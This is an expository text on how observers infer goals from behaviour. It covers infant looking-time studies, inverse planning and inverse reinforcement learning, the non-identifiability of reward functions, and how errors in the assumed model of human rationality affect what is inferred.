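The infants first saw a ball with a face jump over barriers 3, 5 or 6 units high. In the test, the barrier was only 1 unit high, and the ball made either a high jump they had seen before or a new, lower one, so neither path was straight. To check whether infants simply like high jumps, a second experiment placed the barriers beyond the goal throughout, so the jumps were unnecessary. In the third, the infants first watched these unnecessary jumps and then, for the first time, saw a low barrier in the ball's way.

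| What infants saw first | Test | Looking at high jump | Looking at low jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps over tall barriers | Low barrier in the way | 16.2 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Unnecessary jumps | No barrier in the way | 11.2 seconds | 12.8 seconds |
| Unnecessary jumps | Low barrier in the way | 12.5 seconds | 10.2 seconds |

Infants looked reliably longer at the high jump in the first and third experiments, but not in the second. The third result is the most informative because it rules out a simpler explanation of the first. In the first experiment, the ball had always cleared the barrier by 3.5 units, as did the low jump in the test, so infants could have learned that margin. In the third, they had seen no such pattern and had only watched the ball waste effort. Liu and Spelke conclude that six-month-olds have a general expectation that agents keep their effort low, and apply it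 even to an agent that has not done so before. In terms of the formula, the infants did not conclude from the unnecessary jumps that this ball had a low β in every situation.

The groups were small, and the difference between the first two experiments was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded one influential infant from the analysis. Liu and Spelke also note that the infants may have considered only the length or curve of the path, rather than effort in general.

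*Teleological Stance*, a student thesis (Wik, 2021), gives a broader estimate by pooling 15 papers with 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. In 36 conditions where the agent had first acted efficiently, infants looked longer at inefficient actions, with a standardized difference of 0.43. In 17 control conditions, where most of the agents had first acted inefficiently, the estimate was −0.07, not reliably different from zero.

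The 0.43 is probably too high. Both of Wik's tests suggested that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and the results varied more between studies than chance would explain. The effect of age is also uncertain. In Wik's data, the difference was largest at 12 to 14 months (0.83) and not reliable at three and a half months (0.19). Kunin and colleagues found the opposite age trend, though in a different mix of studies and ages.

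Infants can apparently use the efficiency assumption to infer an unseen obstacle as well as a goal. Wik describes an experiment by Csibra and colleagues in which a screen hid the area beneath a jumping ball. Twelve-month-olds, but not nine-month-olds, looked longer when the screen was removed and there was no obstacle, as if they had inferred one from the jump. The formula also works if the observer knows the goal and the action and solves for the environment.

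### The cheaper of two goals

If people try to limit their effort, they should also choose the nearer of two equally good objects. The evidence on whether infants expect this is mixed.

In *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024) showed 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months a video of a character that could go to either of two identical balls, one closer than the other. The video froze before the character picked a direction. When looking at the balls, the infants spent 61 percent of the time on the closer one. The data were about 74 times more probable if infants favoured the closer ball than if they had no preference (this ratio is called a Bayes factor).

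Infants might look at the closer ball only because they come to it first when they look away from the character. The researchers therefore also showed the scene without the balls, leaving only two doorways in the same positions. Infants spent 54 percent of the time looking at the closer doorway, which was not evidence of a preference. Ruling out the simpler explanation requires a difference between the two scenes, but comparing them gave a Bayes factor of 0.8, which is practically neutral. The experiment therefore does not establish that the balls made a difference.

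Earlier results also conflict. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues report that in a study by Scott and Baillargeon, 16-month-olds looked longer when someone chose the option that took more effort, while their own earlier study with 10-month-olds found no difference. The younger infants may not have compared the two options, or they may have assumed that an object worth more effort must be more desirable. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues also cite a study in which infants inferred which of two goals an agent preferred from the effort it was willing to spend on each.

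That second explanation follows from inverse planning. An agent that chooses the goal that takes more effort is making a mistake only if it values both goals equally. An observer who is unsure how much the person likes each mug can explain a long reach past the blue mug by concluding that the person likes the red one a lot.

People may also care about something other than effort and the object. In *Better Together*, Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments, each with 24 infants aged 14 months. Two animated characters had to push blocks aside to reach some apples, and could take an easy route or a harder one. When each character had its own block to push on both routes, infants looked longer if the characters chose the harder route (10.3 seconds compared with 8.1). When the harder route had one large block that the two had to push together, infants instead looked longer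 if the characters took the easy route and worked separately (7.5 seconds compared with 6.0). When both routes required teamwork, there was no evidence that infants expected the characters to choose the easier one.

One interpretation is that infants treat working together as rewarding in itself, but the third experiment makes it doubtful that they weigh this reward against effort in a single calculation. A learner whose formula counts only effort will misread people who value company. If two housemates always carry the breakfast tray together, a robot that assumes they want to save effort may take over and deprive them of something they enjoy.

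### From a list of goals to a reward function

A short list of goals can't easily capture preferences of different strengths, so inverse reinforcement learning looks for a whole reward function instead. In its basic form, it requires the demonstrated action in every situation to be at least as good as any alternative:

Q(situation, demonstrated action) ≥ Q(situation, any other action)

Even a reward function that gives zero to everything meets this condition. The condition also doesn't allow for mistakes, so if the person picks up the wrong mug one morning, the learner has to find a reward function that makes that mug the best choice.

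Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, deals with errors in much the same way as inverse planning. The designer first chooses some features to describe a path, such as its length, the mug it ends at, and whether it crosses a laptop. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of these features, and the learner's task is to find the weights. If actions always have their intended effect, the model assumes that

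P(path) ∝ exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

where each f is the amount of a feature in the path and each w is its weight. Better paths are more probable, but worse ones remain possible. The learner finds the weights by repeating four steps:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Use a planner to calculate how much of each feature the model expects in the person's paths.
3. Compare this with the average amount in the demonstrations.
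4. Raise the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than in the model's predictions, lower the weight of any that is less common, and return to step 2.

The process stops when the predicted averages match the demonstrated ones. Many probability distributions over paths would match those averages. The exponential formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly and so adds no assumptions about the person's paths beyond what the features record.

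Suppose two mugs are equally easy to reach, and over 100 mornings the person takes the red one 88 times and the blue one 12 times. With equal weights, the model predicts 50 of each, so the learner raises the weight for red and lowers the weight for blue. It stops when the weights differ by about 2, because that difference gives odds of e² to 1, or about 88 to 12. The same difference in value gave a probability of 0.88 in the earlier example.

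If the person takes the red mug on all 100 mornings, no difference in reward between the mugs is large enough to match the data exactly, so the weights keep growing. Designers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for large weights, which acts as a prior against extreme preferences.

The method has no separate β, because larger weights already make the person's choices more consistent. The demonstrations alone can't show whether the person likes the red mug slightly and chooses carefully, or likes it a lot and chooses carelessly.

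The two methods can also assign different probabilities to equally good routes. Suppose three such routes lead to the shelf. One goes left around a table, and the other two go right and then split. The maximum-entropy method gives each complete route a probability of one third. Baker and colleagues' model assigns probabilities one step at a time, so it gives the left route one half and the other two one quarter each. An observer using that model would consider the left route more typical than either right-hand route, although the person has no reason to prefer it.

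In a 2005 paper, Baker and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning as perhaps the closest method to how people reason about intentions. But they argue that people usually attribute goals with more structure than a conventional reward function has, such as reaching a particular object by a preferred route. A short list of structured goals lets an observer learn a lot from a single reach, as long as the true goal is on the list. A weighted reward function can represent finer preferences, but it usually takes more demonstrations to estimate the weights, and the learner has to plan again each time it adjusts them.

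## Why the same actions fit many goals

Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning both depend on the observer's rationality model, which may be wrong. But even if the model is exactly right, including the value of β, and the observer can watch indefinitely, the observer may still be unable to work out the goal.

Take an observer at the mug shelf who gives "the red mug" a prior probability of 0.7 and "the mug on the left" 0.3. Until the swap, both goals give every action the same probability. If that probability is 0.88 for the first step to the left, then

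P(red mug | step left) = (0.7 × 0.88) ÷ (0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.88) = 0.7

The 0.88 cancels out, as does the probability of every later action, so the observer will still be 70 percent sure of the red mug after ten thousand mornings. Those mornings do rule out other goals, such as the blue mug. Statisticians call a quantity *partially identifiable* when unlimited data would narrow it down to a set of possibilities but not to a single one.

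### Rewards that fit any behaviour

When the candidates are reward functions rather than a short list of goals, even more of them fit the same actions. The best-known example is the reward function that gives zero to everything, which fits all behaviour equally well, as does any other constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) credits the zero-reward example to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper.

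Ruling out constant reward functions does not help much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer who knows the one best action in each situation can give that action any positive reward and all others zero. This reward function also fits the person's actions perfectly, but it is just their policy in another form.

A person's choices reveal more about their rewards if they sometimes make mistakes. When β is known, the earlier record of 88 red mornings and 12 blue ones rules out a constant reward and shows how much more the red mug is worth. If the person never made mistakes, their choices would show only that the red mug is worth more. This works only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula, as they do in most of the results below.

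### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart. They let the reward for a step depend on the situation, the action and the situation that results. For a person who chooses noisily with a known β in one fixed environment, two reward functions produce the same observed behaviour if, and only if, some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

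- **Potential shaping** gives every situation a number Φ, which is zero once the task has ended. It then adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each step.
- **Redistribution** changes the rewards for the different possible results of an action but keeps their average the same.
- **Masking** changes the rewards for steps that the person can never take.

Potential shaping has no effect on behaviour because its additions cancel out along a path. Over a path through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they come to

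[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every path from the same starting situation by the same amount, so the best path remains the best. In effect, it gives the person reward early for good things to come and subtracts it later.

If the person never makes mistakes, many more changes to the rewards leave the behaviour the same. These include any change that keeps the same best actions in every situation, such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. When the observer sees only the situations that such a person visits, the rewards in other situations can vary even more. For example, if no laptop was ever in the way, the observer can't tell how large the penalty is for coffee on the keyboard.

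### Which ambiguities cause trouble

Many of these ambiguities don't matter. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates "representational" ambiguity, which it treats as superficial, from "experimental" ambiguity, which an observer can reduce by watching behaviour in other environments.

Positive scaling is superficial in this sense. Doubling every reward doubles the total for every plan, so a planner makes the same choices in any kitchen. The scale would matter if a robot had to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Potential shaping is also harmless, because the cancellation above holds wherever the actions lead, as long as γ stays the same and the learner recalculates the additions for the resulting situations.

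Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes is harmless only while those outcomes keep the same probabilities. Suppose that pulling a mug from a crowded shelf works cleanly half the time and knocks over another mug the other half, and that the person's behaviour shows that a pull is worth 1 on average. The rewards for a clean pull and a messy one could be 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or −8 and 10. On a tidy shelf, where every pull is clean, the same action would be worth 2, 0 or −8 respectively.

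Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any set of actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one, and any values chosen for those actions, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the actions exactly those average rewards in the new environment. The result is this strong because the reward can depend on the outcome in any way. An observer can avoid it by assuming that the reward depends only on the situation and the action, but under that assumption potential shaping can change which actions are best in the new environment.

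### Two rewards that agree until the swap

Suppose the person's hand starts between the mugs. They move left or right, take the mug there and drink from it, which ends the task. Moving scores 0, drinking from the red mug scores 4, and drinking from the blue one scores 0. With γ at 0.5, moving left on an ordinary morning is worth 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and moving right is worth 0. With β at 1, the person moves left with probability 0.88.

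We can now apply potential shaping, with Φ equal to 4 while the person is holding the red mug and 0 otherwise. The reward for moving left becomes 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2, and the reward for drinking from the red mug becomes 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = 0. The person now gets 2 for picking up the mug instead of 4 for drinking from it a step later, but still moves left with probability 0.88.

The learner's behavior after the swap depends on whether it assigns the value 2 to the result, "ending up with the red mug", or to the action, "moving left". If its reward function can't represent results, it has to assign the value to the action.

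| Reward function | Ordinary morning: left | Ordinary morning: right | After the swap: left | After the swap: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for drinking from the red mug | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 for ending up with the red mug | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 for moving left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

On ordinary mornings, a reward for the drink and a reward for moving left predict every action with the same probability. After the swap, they lead to opposite moves. The learner in the bottom row inferred a reward function that fits its data and planned well for it, but it still learned "reach left".

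Cao and colleagues show how much freedom of this kind there is. They assume that rewards depend only on the situation and the action, and that the agent gets a small bonus for varying its actions, which again makes better actions exponentially more likely. The observer can then pick any value v for each situation, meaning how well things will go from there on, and exactly one reward function will match both those values and the observed policy π:

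reward(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the next situations)

In the mug example, setting v to 4 for holding the red mug gives the reward for drinking, and setting it to 0 gives the reward for moving left. The behaviour does not show which reward is right, because it depends on both what the person gets now and what they expect later.

Counting gives the same answer. With 100 situations and 5 actions, there are 500 unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so each situation supplies only 4 independent numbers, or 400 in total. That leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the rewards, however long the observer watches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions, including continuous ones. In a fixed environment, an observer still can't distinguish rewards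 that differ only by potential shaping or in events that never occur.

### Watching in more than one environment

A false reward function that fits one environment will often fail in another. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to recover the reward function up to an added constant, which makes no difference to behaviour in their setting. The conditions are demanding:

- The observer sees two agents with the same reward function, or one agent twice.
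- It knows their policies exactly, along with β, the discount rates and the effects of every action.
- The environments or the discount rates differ enough that no set of values v, other than a constant one, can explain away the same rewards in both.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the last condition into one that a computer can check. For each action a, the matrices T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ contain the probabilities of moving from each situation to every other in the two environments. The researchers placed I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and stacked the results for all actions. With n situations, the observer can recover the reward function up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. There are 2n unknown values, n for each environment,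 so this rank leaves only one free.

In their simulations, the condition held for a 100-cell grid where moves went astray 20 percent of the time in one version and 40 percent in the other. It also held when only the discount rate changed. The mug example shows why changing the discount rate is informative. Suppose the person is in a hurry and γ falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the reward is for drinking, moving left is now worth only 0.4, and the person does it with probability 0.60. If the reward is for the move itself, the probability stays at 0.88. But changing γ can't distinguish a reward for "moving left" from one for "ending up with the red mug", since both arrive immediately. Telling those apart requires moving the mugs.

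Some ambiguities remain however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function is never identifiable if part of the situation changes independently of the person and everything else in the model. For example, if a person has no control over the temperature of kitchens, their actions in any number of them won't show whether they enjoy a warm one. This doesn't matter for a robot that only fetches mugs, but it would for one that can also turn up the heating.

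A reward function can therefore be unidentifiable and still transfer. According to Rolland and colleagues, every reward that fits two observed environments gives optimal behaviour in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow down the possible rewards. They tested this in a grid where wind pushed the agent. Observing four experts, each in a different wind pattern, did not identify the full reward function but gave enough information to plan optimally for other wind patterns.

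### When the demonstrations are limited

These theorems assume perfect knowledge of the person's policy, which nobody has. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the rank condition holds but the learner can still get the reward backwards.

Suppose an agent moves between two places, A and B, and wants to be in B. It is observed in two environments, one where its actions have no effect on where it ends up and one where they have a tiny effect. The agent acts almost at random in both, as would an agent that wanted to avoid B. The tiny effect is enough to satisfy the rank condition, but with a limited number of demonstrations, a learner may infer the true reward with its sign reversed. It will then steer away from B in a new environment where actions do control the outcome.

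Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ, which measures how different the unidentifiable parts of the reward are in the two environments. If a reward function fits both experts with an error of at most e, then

loss in any new environment ≤ e ÷ (constant × sin²(θ/2))

When θ is small, making it ten times smaller weakens the guarantee about a hundredfold. The constant can also be tiny, so the guarantee may require an extremely good fit. As expected, in a windy grid experiment, rewards learned from two experts transferred better when stronger wind made the two environments more different. A reward learned in a single environment also has a guarantee, but only for environments that are similar enough.

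Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound on the loss in a new environment that has two parts, only one of which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other part comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but did not affect behaviour in any of the observed ones, so it can be reduced only by choosing different environments to observe.

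They tested several methods on small random environments with 20 situations and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table shows each method's loss in the worst new environment, multiplied by 100. The ten training environments differed from each other by about the same amount in one version of the experiment and by uneven amounts in the other.

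| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward inference, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Imitation designed for varied environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Reward inference, all ten environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward inference, learner chooses the environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |

Reward inference from one environment did worse than plain copying, because planning for a reward function doesn't help if the part that matters in the new environment is arbitrary. When the environments differed evenly, reward inference cut its loss by more than 80 percent, but imitation designed for varied environments did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from the variety of the data. In the uneven set, watching the expert in all ten environments in turn was barely better than cloning from one,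 and the learner did clearly better only when it could choose which environments to watch. The simulated experts followed the assumed noise formula exactly, so people would probably be harder to learn from.

### What a prior can settle

When the demonstrations fit several goals, the learner can still use a prior to choose between them. If the prior gives the red mug a probability of 0.7, the learner fetches the red mug after the swap, and it will be right 70 percent of the time if the prior is accurate.

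A prior can be well supported, but only by evidence from outside this person's ordinary mornings. If a learner had seen a thousand other people's mugs swapped, and 950 of those people had followed their mug, it would have reason to start with a probability of about 0.95 that this person will do the same. But it could still be wrong about the person with the stiff shoulder, who takes whatever is on the left.

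Many learners instead favour simple goals, as Baker and colleagues' 2005 model did. This helps them avoid contrived explanations, such as "the red mug until the first of next month, then the blue one". It helps less in choosing between "red mug" and "reach left", because which is simpler depends on how the learner describes the world. "Red mug" is the shorter description if the learner represents a kitchen as a set of coloured objects, but "reach left" may be shorter if it records the angles of its own joints.

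A stronger kind of prior excludes some reward functions altogether. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls independently of its decisions. The firm's behaviour in two environments was not enough to identify its reward function. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the same behaviour determined the weights exactly. In the kitchen, a learner could assume that only the mug in the person's hand matters. That rules out "2 for moving left" before the first morning, but if the assumption is false, the learner may never find out from the demonstrations.

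Treating all rewards as equally likely also introduces a bias. Suppose there is one mug on the counter and two in a cupboard that takes no effort to open. If the observer draws each mug's reward at random from the same range, the best mug will be in the cupboard two times out of three. So before seeing the person do anything, the observer already expects them to open the cupboard. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proves that this kind of bias can arise whether the expert is perfect or noisy.

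The same paper constructs priors that give every policy equal weight in the environment where the expert acts. For a perfect expert, averaging over all the rewards that fit the demonstrations gives a reward of 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action in each situation the expert visited. A planner that maximises this reward repeats the expert's actions as often as it can. In the paper's simulations, it did so even in a grid where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction. A learner with no preference between policies therefore does something close to copying, and would reach left after the swap. To follow the red mug, it needs to assume in advance that people are more likely to care about mugs than about directions.

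A learner can also plan for the worst case, which requires no prior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever performs best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. If the robot can bring only one mug after the swap, and either mistake would be equally bad, the rule favours neither mug. If it can carry two, it should bring both under this rule, provided that an extra mug is less of a nuisance than the wrong one.

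## When the model of the person is wrong

If an observer's rationality model is wrong, the observer can also be wrong about what the person wants, because it has to infer a different goal to explain the same actions. People hold false beliefs, plan only a few steps ahead and act out of habit, so every simple rationality model is wrong to some degree.

### A walk to a closed café

Suppose a person walks to a café they believe is open, but it is closed for the holidays. An observer knows it is closed and knows of an open café in the other direction.

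If the observer assumes that the person also knows about the closure, wanting coffee is a poor explanation of the walk. Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.8 that the person wants coffee and 0.2 that they want a stroll along this street. Under the observer's assumption, someone who wants coffee would come this way with probability 0.05, and someone who wants a stroll would do so with probability 0.5. Seeing the walk then lowers the probability that the person wants coffee from 0.8 to 0.29, and the observer concludes that the person probably likes the street.

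An observer who infers belief and desire together considers every combination of the two. If what people believe about the café does not depend on what they want, the formula is

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief) × P(desire)

Suppose the observer thinks it 90 percent likely that the person has not heard about the closure.

| The person wants | The person thinks the café is | Prior | Probability of this walk | Posterior |
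|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Open | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Coffee | Closed | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| A stroll | Open | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| A stroll | Closed | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The probability that the person wants coffee is now 0.87. The next morning, a robot that had inferred this goal would go to the open café, while one that had copied the walk would end up at a locked door.

Baker and colleagues developed a model of this kind in a 2017 paper on how people attribute beliefs, desires and percepts to one another. This approach makes actions harder to interpret because more explanations fit each one. If someone walks past an open café, they may dislike it or think it is closed. The observer needs other evidence to tell which, such as whether the person could see the sign or what they do when they reach the door.

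People can also have false beliefs about how things work. A person steering a robot arm with unfamiliar controls may move it away from the object they want. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues estimated such beliefs from people's behaviour, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that doing so made the inferred rewards more accurate.

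### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from planning errors

The observer outside the café still assumed that the person acted sensibly on their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer who assumes nothing cannot learn from behaviour how well the person plans.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer is assumed to know the person's policy for every possible situation, and looks for pairs of p and R that produce it.

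Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. Behaviour alone therefore does not rule out any reward function.

A planner that ignores rewards may seem too contrived to worry about, but a second construction starts from a perfectly ordinary explanation. If p and R explain the behaviour, define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

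−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

If p is rational and R rewards having the red mug, the first pair describes someone who likes the red mug and takes it, while the second describes someone who hates it but always makes the worst choice for themselves. Both take the red mug on an ordinary morning and still take it after the mugs swap places, so watching them in more kitchens does not help tell them apart. A robot meant to bring the right mug needs to know the difference, because the second person would be happier with the blue one. Asking would not help either, since the second person would ask for the mug they hate.

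Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Turning one pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length.

Some unhelpful pairs of planner and reward are among the simplest that fit the person's behavior. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do in each situation, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. These pairs are simple because they contain almost nothing beyond the information needed to generate the person's policy, which any pair that fits must contain.

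Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person is more complicated than these. It would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also assume a programming language that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

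One objection is that people work out each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and how sensibly they act. They call these normative assumptions, and suggest building a small set of them into machines. The assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones rules out a person who always acts against their own interests. In the formula exp(β × Q), this means β must be positive. Ruling out someone who simply wants to make the movements they make requires a further assumption, for example that people care mostly about results.

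The theorem therefore shows that successful goal inference depends on assumptions that behaviour can't confirm, not that goal inference must fail. Few people would dispute these assumptions in the case of mugs, but people agree less about which choices are irrational in general. Armstrong and Mindermann cite differences between cultures, and experiments in which people changed their minds about which of their own choices were rational.

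The theorem also covers only behaviour, so knowing how a person reaches a decision could help. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. But an observer who examines the procedure still has to interpret which part of it stands for "chance of winning".

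### How much a small error matters

No designer can describe a person's planning exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct goal. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors are harmless for a learner that uses the exp(β × Q) formula and has unlimited data from one environment.

| Error in the assumed model | What the learner can still rely on |
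|---|---|
| β is wrong | The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly |
| The noise follows another formula, but the best actions are still the most probable | The inferred reward has the correct best policies |
| The discount rate γ is wrong | Neither |
| The effects of actions are wrong | Neither |

A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the reward, but it can make an observer who has seen only one reach far too confident. A learner that assumes the person never makes mistakes has neither guarantee for any kind of error.

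The 2022 paper examined only whether the inferred reward led to exactly the right policies or ranking, and suggested that a slightly wrong discount rate would presumably lead to similar ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) checked this using a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, the reward it infers is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The same is true if the learner is wrong about the effects of actions, like the observer who ignored the person's false belief about the café.

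The proof uses potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. Suppose a person can walk straight to the mug shelf or stop at the sink first. Potential shaping could add 900 to the reward for going to the sink and subtract 1,000 from the reward for continuing from there to the shelf. If the person's discount rate is 0.9, the later loss counts as 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the changes cancel out and the person behaves as before. At a rate of 0.89, the loss counts as only 890, so stopping at the sink gains 10 points, which can outweigh an ordinary preference for the direct route.

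A person with a rate of 0.9 therefore behaves identically under the original and the altered reward, while a learner that assumes 0.89 treats the two rewards as different. Because the behaviour is the same, the learner will infer the same reward whichever one is true. Larger additions and subtractions can make the two rewards almost opposite, and then any reward the learner infers is at least about 0.5 away from one of them.

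This example is a worst case, since few people's reward functions would assign 900 to visiting a sink. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out such reward functions in advance might restore some guarantees, as long as the true one is still among the candidates.

Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they also start with a bad case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person whose action probabilities are arbitrarily close to the assumed model's, but whose reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The person's behaviour differs from the model only in tiny regions around the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

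They then prove that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations the person visits. The constant c comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, this condition requires that if an action becomes less attractive as some part of the reward increases, a further increase cannot make it attractive again. The condition often holds, but it fails in the paper's example of a three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best action when a parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The proof also assumes that the data identify one true reward.

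For a person with false beliefs about the effects of their actions, the paper gives an upper limit on the error in the model:

2 × number of actions × largest reward ÷ (1 − γ)² × largest error in the beliefs

This limit shrinks in proportion to the error, but it can be very loose. The paper's grid experiments had 5 actions, rewards of up to 4 and a γ of 0.98, which makes the multiplier 100,000. The experiments are therefore a better guide than the formula to the effects of realistic errors.

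In those experiments, simulated people could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer one worth less. Some underestimated the 30 percent chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the person.

The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play would misread where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and gradually mixed its behaviour into the assumed model. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model became more like the players, with no sudden failures.

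Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the error by the plain distance between reward parameters, which can be small even when two rewards imply opposite preferences. They also object to the assumption that only one reward fits best, which is false in most real problems.

The two sets of results are compatible because the learner in each of Hong and colleagues' experiments had to estimate only one number, the value of the goal or the position of the pad. It could not represent a reward that gave 900 points for visiting the sink. A designer has reason to expect small errors in the model of the person to cause only small errors in the inferred reward when a few known quantities can describe what the person wants, but not when the reward can take any form.

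### People who plan only a few steps ahead

The usual rationality model treats mistakes as random slips in carrying out a good plan, but people also make mistakes because they stop planning too early. Someone might use their only key on the first door they see, then find they need it for another.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this limit into goal inference. Their model assumes that a person plans as follows:

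1. Search for a route to the goal, but give up after exploring a random number of possibilities.
2. Follow the partial plan to the most promising point found.
3. Plan again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action. It extends a plan only once the person has reached the end of it, so it doesn't need to calculate the best policy for every goal in advance.

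In one test, an agent moved through a maze of locked doors to reach one of three gems. Eight people watched ten of these journeys, six of which involved a detour or failure, and rated how likely each gem was to be the goal. The limited-planning model's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with their average ratings, compared with 0.51 for the standard model with random slips. When the agent turned back to fetch a second key, people changed their minds about its goal, and the limited-planning model's estimates also shifted. The standard model's estimates did not, because it treated turning back as the correction of an earlier slip.

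The new model was less clearly better at identifying the true goal. The table shows how often each model ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and after three quarters of each journey. The standard model had an unrealistic advantage because it was given in advance the situations the agent would visit. Without this information, its calculations failed to converge in most of the larger tasks.

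| Task | Limited planning, at ¼ | Standard model, at ¼ | Limited planning, at ¾ | Standard model, at ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi, 3 goals | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Spelling words with blocks, 5 goals | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 goals | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The limited-planning model did better early in three of the four tasks, but worse later in all four. The researchers had also generated the imperfect journeys with the same planning model, which gave it an advantage.

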